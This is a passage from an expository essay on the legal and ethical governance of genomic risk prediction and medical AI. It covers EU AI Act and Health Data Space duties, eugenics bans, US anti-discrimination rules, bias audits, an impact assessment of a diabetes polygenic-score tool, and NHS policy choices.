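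The objection is right about numbers, but it does not show that rights are useless to engineers. Engineers already work with general duties, such as the duty to make a medical device safe, which regulators and standards bodies turn into detailed requirements.

### Harm to groups

Human rights usually belong to individuals, but some of the harm from genetic data falls on groups. The Havasupai objected to research that stigmatised their community, and the race-science papers insulted millions of people whose DNA was not in the data. Both groups can be harmed even if no individual member appears in a result.

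Human rights law gives groups some protection. The Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (2008), which covers genetic tests for health purposes, bans genetic discrimination against people as individuals or as members of a group. It also requires measures against stigmatisation. The protocol binds only countries that ratify it, and it does not apply to tests on embryos or tests for research. For indigenous peoples such as the Havasupai, the *UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples* (2007) recognises collective control over their human and genetic resources, but it is not binding.

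Courts can also rely on group statistics to find discrimination. In the Czech city of Ostrava, officials used psychological tests to place children in special schools for pupils with intellectual disabilities. Figures submitted to the European Court of Human Rights suggested that Roma children were 27 times as likely as other children to be placed in these schools. In *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007), the court ruled that this was indirect discrimination. It did not examine the 18 applicants' cases individually, because as members of the Roma community they had necessarily suffered the same treatment. The court was also concerned that the tests had not taken account of Roma children's particular circumstances. A patient could make a similar argument about a polygenic score developed only for Europeans.

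Human rights law offers weaker protection when the harm lies in a message. Heidi Crowter, who has Down's syndrome, challenged the British law that allows abortion after 24 weeks if the child would be seriously disabled. She argued that it implies disabled people's lives are worth less. English courts rejected her case in 2021 and 2022, and the Court of Appeal held that her perception of the law's message did not amount to an interference with her rights. The UN disability committee had criticised the law in 2017. If offence at an act of Parliament does not amount to an interference, even a hurtful advertisement for embryo screening is unlikely to violate anyone's human rights.

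### What counts as a eugenic practice

The EU Charter bans eugenic practices without defining them. The official explanations, reprinted in *Article 3* by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, refer to organised selection programmes that involve, for example, sterilisation campaigns, forced pregnancy or compulsory ethnic marriage. The explanations do not have the force of law, but courts use them to interpret the Charter. On this reading, it is clear that the ban covers the eugenic programmes of the twentieth century but not a couple's choice among their own embryos.

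France uses a similar idea in its criminal law, which sets a penalty of up to 30 years in prison for eugenic practices that aim to organise the selection of persons. The word "organise" limits the crime to programmes and leaves out a family's own decision, and French law allows embryo testing for serious genetic diseases. A crime with such a severe penalty needs a narrow definition, because people must be able to know in advance what is illegal.

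The European Court of Human Rights has also refused to accept fear of eugenics as a general justification for restrictions. Rosetta Costa and Walter Pavan, an Italian couple, both carried the variant for cystic fibrosis and already had a child with the disease. They wanted to test their embryos, but Italian law forbade it. The government argued, among other things, that the ban avoided a risk of eugenic selection. In 2012 the court ruled that the ban was disproportionate, since Italian law allowed the couple to end a pregnancy if the foetus had cystic fibrosis. The judgment protects couples who want to avoid a specific disease, but it does not imply a right to rank embryos by IQ, which would serve no comparable medical need.

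The hardest case is a voluntary programme in which a government offers free embryo screening, recommends the embryo with the highest health score, and measures success by the money saved on disabled children. The government would argue that the Charter does not apply, because the official examples all involve force or mass campaigns. But Article 3 does not mention coercion, and the programme would be organised and aim at selection. It would also be hard to reconcile with Article 2 of the Oviedo Convention, which puts the interests of the human being above "the sole interest of society or science".

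The Charter's ban applies less clearly to separate private choices, even if they have a similar effect. In a 2020 report on bioethics, Catalina Devandas, then the UN expert on disability, warned that where prejudice against disabled people is widespread, many individual decisions could produce a eugenic outcome without any state programme. Troy Duster's concern is similar, and the ban does not address it. Extending the ban to private choices would require courts to judge parents' motives, and could stop couples like Costa and Pavan from avoiding a serious disease in their children. The law would be better used to regulate those who organise the selection, such as clinics, companies and health services, and to enforce disabled people's rights to care and insurance so that parents are not choosing under pressure.

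## Duties on developers, health services and data holders

Courts usually apply human rights law only after someone has been harmed. More detailed laws impose duties in advance on the companies that build prediction tools, the health services that use them and the institutions that hold the data. Suppose a company wants to build a tool that predicts breast cancer from genes and health records, and sell it to EU hospitals. The European Health Data Space, a 2025 EU law, will govern the company's access to records, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 will govern the tool. Few of these duties apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed much of the AI Act.

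| Stage | Main rule | Who it concerns | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining health records | Health Data Space: permits and banned uses | Data holders and applicants | 26 March 2029, or 26 March 2031 for genetic data |
| Checking for bias | AI Act: permission to use sensitive data | Developers and users of AI | Summer 2026 |
| Pricing life and health insurance | AI Act: high-risk rules | Developers and insurers | 2 December 2027 |
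| Assessing effects on rights before use | AI Act: impact assessment | Insurers, and public services for listed uses | 2 December 2027 |
| Designing and using medical AI | AI Act: high-risk rules | Developers and hospitals | 2 August 2028 |
| Updating older systems | AI Act: high-risk rules | Developers and users of systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

### Permission to use health records

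Under the Health Data Space, hospitals, registries and biobanks will have to supply records when a national access body approves a request. A company would apply to this body, stating why it wants the data, and receive a permit if approved. It would then work on a secure platform and could download only anonymous results. Training and testing medical AI is a permitted purpose. Patients can opt out without giving a reason.

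No permit can allow anyone to use the data to make decisions that harm a person or group, offer worse terms for a job, refuse insurance or raise premiums. For example, an insurer could not train a pricing model on other people's records and then charge similar customers more. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, a much stronger deterrent than NIH's three-year suspension of Bryan Pesta.

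The ban covers only data obtained through the new system. An insurer can still use records that customers hand over, unless national insurance law forbids it. The list of banned uses also does not include stigmatising research. An access body could reject an application to rank ethnic groups by IQ because the project serves no health purpose, but, like NIH, it would depend on applicants to describe their projects honestly.

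Genetic data will enter the system more than two and a half years after the AI Act starts to require representative training data for medical tools. Until then, developers will have to find such data in existing biobanks, where most participants are of European descent.

### What the AI Act requires of developers

The AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. A medical tool is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to check it before sale, as it does for most software that predicts disease. An annex lists other high-risk uses, including risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. The Act also applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

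The Act may not cover a classic polygenic score. It defines AI as a system that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions or decisions, whereas such a score is a weighted sum whose weights researchers have already fixed. A company might therefore avoid the Act by choosing a simpler formula, even though it can be just as unfair as a neural network.

If the Act does apply, the developer must manage risks throughout the tool's life, use sufficiently representative data, and look for biases and correct them. It must also tell hospitals how accurate the tool is, including for particular groups where appropriate. The developer must also state what the data are supposed to measure, which could help expose biased labels. The maker of a tool like the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied would have to write down its assumption that spending on patients reflects how much care they need, and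 a regulator could then ask for evidence.

The Act does not limit how much a model's accuracy can differ between groups. It requires insurers to check their pricing models for bias and assess the models' effects, but it does not forbid them from charging a woman more because a model correctly predicts cancer.

The 2026 amendments delayed the high-risk rules by 16 months for uses listed in the annex and by a year for medical devices. The European Union said it delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A tool first sold in July 2028 can stay outside the rules until its developer significantly changes the design, and the developer may keep selling identical copies. The 2030 deadline limits this exemption for systems meant for public authorities, but a private clinic could keep using an unchanged tool indefinitely.

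### Whether device law is enough

Most of the AI Act may still stop applying to medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving them to a part of the Act where only a few of its provisions would apply, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Two committees of the European Parliament sought the same change in the 2026 amendments. The final text moved machinery but left medical devices where they were. Taylor Wessing expects the dispute to continue in the revision of device law (*AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, 2026).

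The industry argues that the two sets of rules overlap. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of software that detects cancer in tissue samples. Its maker already has to prove that it works and monitor its safety after sale, so a separate procedure for the AI would repeat the work "without adding a single meaningful patient safety check". Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) replies that the tools would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the obligations that give it meaning.

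An AI tool can perform well on average and badly for a minority. Suppose it identifies 50 per cent of the people who later develop a disease in one group but 27 per cent in another, and the second group makes up a tenth of all such people in the trial. The overall figure is about 48 per cent, which hides the gap. The AI Act requires developers to look for such gaps. Device law covers much of the same ground as the Act, and duplicate paperwork does not help patients. But if the EU moves medical devices from the Act to device law, it should first add the duty to look for these gaps to device law.

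The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) reports that several governments support limiting the AI Act's role, while some want device law to include more specific AI requirements. Parliament aims to vote on its position on the revision in early 2027. Separately, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, so that developers can skip the matching duty in the AI Act. Developers therefore do not yet know exactly which rules will apply to them in August 2028.

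### What a hospital owes its patients

A hospital that uses high-risk AI will have to assign trained people to oversee it and give them the authority to overrule it. The Act refers to people's tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. Oversight did little in the American spending case, where doctors mostly followed the ranking. Reviewers can add little to a score unless they have other information that gives them a reason to disagree, for example that a patient's family history is incomplete or that her DNA differs greatly from the training data.

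Some organisations must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they start using a system. The assessment describes how they will use the system, whom it affects, what could go wrong, who oversees it and how people can complain. The 2026 amendments let organisations reuse parts of the separate assessment that data protection law already requires.

This duty covers only uses listed in the annex, so a hospital does not have to carry out an assessment merely because its tool is a high-risk medical device. The annex includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare, and systems that triage emergency patients. A public service that used software to allocate places in a care programme would probably have to assess it, but a hospital whose tool gives doctors an estimate of a woman's breast cancer risk probably would not, even if the estimate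 determines who gets an early scan.

The AI Act's right to an explanation has the same limit. People can ask what part a system played in a decision that seriously affects them, but only if the annex lists the use. The 2026 amendments postponed the classification this right depends on, though not the right itself, so patients probably cannot rely on the right before December 2027.

Data protection law may help sooner. The GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can be such a decision if lenders rely heavily on it. A patient could make the same argument about a risk score that staff nearly always follow. She could then ask for a human review and, under a 2025 ruling, for a clear explanation of how the system used her data.

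Anyone, including a patient group, who suspects a breach of the AI Act can complain to the national authority that enforces it. Equality bodies can obtain a company's documents through the same authority.

### What remains of the American rules

American hospitals already have a duty to check their tools for discrimination. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act of 2010 bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule that applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools". Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* explains that the term includes paper flowcharts as well as software. A race multiplier in a kidney equation therefore counts even if a nurse applies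 it by hand.

From 1 May 2025, hospitals had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use a protected trait as an input and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each. This duty works for the kidney equation but works poorly when a tool discriminates through a proxy. The spending model used age and sex but not race, so a hospital could record those two inputs without comparing Black and White patients. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but the hospital would have no prompt to make that comparison.

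HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) confirms that most of the 2024 rule remains in force, including the section on decision tools, after a federal court struck down the provisions on gender identity in October 2025. It is less certain whether anyone will enforce the section on decision tools. As the compliance deadline approached, the American College of Radiology noted that HHS had removed several online guides to the rules and reorganised the department.

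HHS made a larger change in July 2026, when it removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans race discrimination in federally funded programmes. HHS will now enforce Title VI only against intentional discrimination, though it may still treat statistical gaps as evidence of intent. A 2001 Supreme Court ruling had already stopped individuals from suing over disparate impact under Title VI. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers, says in *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* that they now effectively have no recourse under that law.

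The July rule did not amend Section 1557, but Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, so HHS may well read the two the same way. Intent is hard to prove in cases about algorithms, because American courts generally ask whether someone acted because of the effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. A hospital that kept using the spending label after reading Obermeyer and colleagues' results could say it only wanted to control costs.

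HHS argues that liability for unequal effects pushed hospitals to sort patients by race to avoid bad statistics. That could happen where the only remedy is a quota. In the spending case, though, the remedy was to train the model on a better label, so that it selected sicker patients of every race without using data on race. HHS also deleted a provision that let organisations give special consideration to race to reach groups they served poorly. Without it, a hospital will find it harder to defend a cancer screening model that uses race to correct for incomplete family histories.

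### WHO's advice

Many countries have no comparable law, but the World Health Organization (WHO) has written guidance they can adopt. Its *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2021) sets out six principles, including protecting patients' autonomy and ensuring accountability and equity. The principles are too general to be used to settle a dispute over a screening threshold.

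WHO's 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, the type of AI behind recent chatbots, recommends that governments require independent audits of widely used models after release, and that auditors publish the results by age, race, disability and similar traits. This breakdown would let patients and researchers see which groups a tool works for. The guidance is not binding, and the AI Act does not require developers to publish such a breakdown.

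### One diabetes tool, assessed before use

Impact assessments are still rare enough that one example is worth following closely. Beuthan and colleagues assessed XPRS, a tool from Seoul National University that explains polygenic scores for type 2 diabetes. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide a score among the variants and genes behind it. For a weighted sum of independent variants, each contribution is:

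contribution of variant i = βᵢ × (copies in this person − average copies)

In the earlier three-variant example of a polygenic score, variant A contributes 0.18, B 0.10 and C −0.04. These add up to 0.24, the amount by which the person's score exceeds the average. A doctor could see that most of the excess comes from variant A.

The 16 authors included doctors, lawyers, ethicists and computer scientists. They began with scenarios of how clinics might use the tool. Three groups, on medicine, technology, and ethics and law, then worked separately to avoid influencing one another. Each described problems in its own words and matched them to seven requirements in the EU's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, so the groups could compare results. The ethics and law group also tried the context analysis from the Council of Europe's HUDERIA method.

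The medical group found that nobody had specified which decision the tool should support. A doctor might use it to choose patients for blood tests or to persuade someone to exercise, and each use needs different evidence. The group also doubted that a chart of genes would help in a short appointment. It asked whether the tool needed so much genetic data and suggested measuring how much the additional variants improve accuracy.

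According to the technical group, the tool should show a confidence level for each prediction and warn the doctor if a patient's DNA falls outside the range of the Korean and Japanese training data. It should also alert doctors and regulators if its accuracy falls below a medically acceptable level, and hospitals should then stop using it. The group acknowledged that doctors ignore warnings that appear too often and that suspending a tool can delay care.

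The ethics and law group was concerned about patients' physical and mental integrity, their privacy, discrimination, and children, whose families might mistake a risk for a certainty. It thought someone was highly likely to try to reuse the scores for insurance or hiring. It also treated the possible benefits as a human rights matter, because better prediction could serve the right to health. The overall verdict was that XPRS was not ready for clinical use.

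The assessment was not independent, because two of the tool's developers were members of the medical group. No doctors or patients had tested the explanations in practice, though the team plans a user study. Beuthan and colleagues called for accuracy thresholds but did not set any. They also did not measure how well the tool works in different groups of people.

The group also used ChatGPT to draft the human rights analysis. The draft raised points the group had missed, but it contained errors, and none of the members could explain its content. A short-staffed hospital may be tempted to do the same without the weeks of discussion that exposed the errors.

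The experts' legal analysis wrongly placed the tool under the creditworthiness entry in the AI Act's annex and concluded that a hospital would owe a fundamental rights impact assessment. The tool would not trigger that duty because it is a medical device outside the annex. The exercise was still useful because it exposed a basic flaw, the missing purpose, while the developers could easily fix it, but it provides no evidence that the tool became fairer.

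### Testing for bias without exposing patients

The ethics and law group wanted strict limits on sensitive data, but checking an algorithm for bias requires some of those data. Harms, Ankeny and colleagues (2026) ask, in *Can AI developers avoid bias in public health applications?*, whether data holders should delete records of patients' ethnicity and income to protect them or keep those records to judge whether an algorithm is fair.

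The amended AI Act lets developers and users of AI process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, if this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias and no other data would do. They must secure the data, share them with nobody and delete them once they have corrected the bias. The original Act gave this permission only to developers of high-risk systems, so the amendment extends it to others, including hospitals.

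Those conditions protect patients but make some checks harder. The ban on sharing could keep an independent auditor from seeing the data. Once the data are deleted, a hospital may have to ask patients about their ethnicity again when the developer updates the tool. The permission also does not require hospitals to test for bias, so a hospital that prefers not to know about bias can choose not to collect the data.

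Small numbers also make bias hard to detect. Suppose a score is meant to identify half of future breast cancers. A hospital uses it on 20,000 women, of whom 1,000 belong to a minority, and 10 of these develop cancer. If the score identified only three of the 10, it might be biased, but a score that identifies half on average would, by chance, identify three or fewer about one time in six. Twenty such hospitals would have about 200 cases between them, enough to distinguish a detection rate of 30 per cent from one of 50 per cent.

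In a federated analysis, each hospital runs the same test on its own data and pools only the totals, so hospitals don't have to share patient records. This is the most promising way to check for bias while protecting privacy, provided the hospitals have recorded ethnicity in the same way. Harms and colleagues point out that the data holders still decide which information a developer can use.

### What developers can control

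Much of the advice on preventing bias assumes that developers control more than they do. Harms and colleagues reviewed 51 articles from 2015 to 2024 that recommended ways for developers of medical AI to reduce bias. Common suggestions were to recruit diverse teams, use representative data, consult patients and monitor the algorithm. Only about nine of the articles (18 per cent) based their arguments on empirical findings. Most of this advice is plausible, but the literature contains little evidence that it works in practice.

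Developers often cannot obtain representative data, because others decided years earlier what to collect. They may adapt an existing model without knowing how its makers trained it. Some have no role in how clinics use their model, so they cannot correct a bias that appears only in clinical use. Small teams may lack the time and skills to consult the public for every product.

The AI Act deals with some of these problems by placing the duties on the company that sells the tool, which can negotiate for data and monitoring in a way an individual engineer cannot. If a company turns someone else's general AI system into a high-risk medical tool, the original developer must hand over documentation, disclose known failures and give access for testing. But it can avoid this duty by stating clearly that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

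Other responsibilities fall on biobanks, which decide whom to recruit, and on hospitals, which see what happens to patients after a prediction. Still, a developer that lacks data on a group can always say so and can advise hospitals not to use the tool for that group. Following that advice would deny the group the tool's benefits but would also protect it from false reassurance.

### Whether audits change outcomes

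Some of the clearest evidence that audits work comes from outside medicine. In 2018, researchers published the error rates of three companies' programs for recognising a person's sex from a photograph. The programs did worst on darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test later that year and reported in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) that error rates for these women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Programs from two companies that the first audit had not named misclassified 31 and 23 per cent of darker-skinned women. Public criticism probably prompted the improvement, although the three companies may already have been working on it.

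A legal duty to audit can achieve little. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The law lets employers judge whether it covers their tools, so a missing audit does not prove that an employer broke it. Hospitals have similar discretion over what counts as a "reasonable effort" under Section 1557.

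In medicine, the spending case shows that an audit can lead to a better label, but the evidence comes from past data. Obermeyer and colleagues did not follow patients to see whether more received care or stayed healthier. The correction of kidney waiting times, made under a binding order to every transplant hospital, did change patients' positions on the list. Regulators should therefore require a correction when an audit finds a serious gap, and later check who received care.

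### Targeted use or prediction for everyone

These duties assume that a health service has already decided to use a prediction tool. The Ada Lovelace Institute and Nuffield Council on Bioethics argue that Britain should first decide how widely to use AI-powered genomic prediction. They recommend using it in specific cases where doctors need the information. They advise the NHS against a mass rollout aimed at reducing demand for care until there is good evidence that this would work.

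Even for targeted use, regulators would set minimum standards of accuracy and reliability, test systems before and during use, and license only those that pass. The law would treat genomic data as personal data even when the holder cannot identify the person. Patients could veto particular uses of their data, such as sharing with certain companies, and nobody could override the veto by claiming that a new purpose was compatible with the original one. A citizens' assembly would consider whether Britain needs a new law against genomic discrimination in areas such as employment and education.

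The two organisations wanted researchers to keep telling people about new uses of their genomic data. But Parliament has since passed the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets organisations reuse personal data for research without telling the people concerned if contacting them would take disproportionate effort.

There are serious arguments for population-wide prediction. Early treatment usually works better than late treatment, and many people who fall ill have no family history that would lead a doctor to test them. Once a laboratory has read a person's variants, it can calculate scores for further diseases at little extra cost. Inviting everyone might also be fairer, because a service that relies on doctors to choose whom to test will favour patients who already see a doctor regularly.

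Genomic prediction may save health services less money than its supporters expect. Suppose a health service moves £100 million a year from hospital treatment to genomic prediction and expects to recover all of it through prevention. If it saves only £30 million, it will be £70 million short while nearly as many patients need treatment. The service could also come to depend on the company that runs the software. And if early scans require a genomic score, a woman who does not want to give her DNA may have to accept a later scan.

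Inviting everyone is also fairer only if the scores, and the care that follows, work for minorities as well.

Between relying on family history and sequencing everyone's genome, a health service has a middle option. It could offer everyone in an age group one genetic test for a disease with an effective preventive treatment, and compare the results with ordinary risk assessment. England's planned trial for cardiovascular disease could provide much of the evidence on whether such testing improves on ordinary assessment, if it reports results separately for people of different ancestry and counts heart attacks prevented as well as people moved to a different risk category. The NHS should have those results before it extends genetic scoring to other diseases, and participants should have legal protection from insurers and employers before they give a sample.
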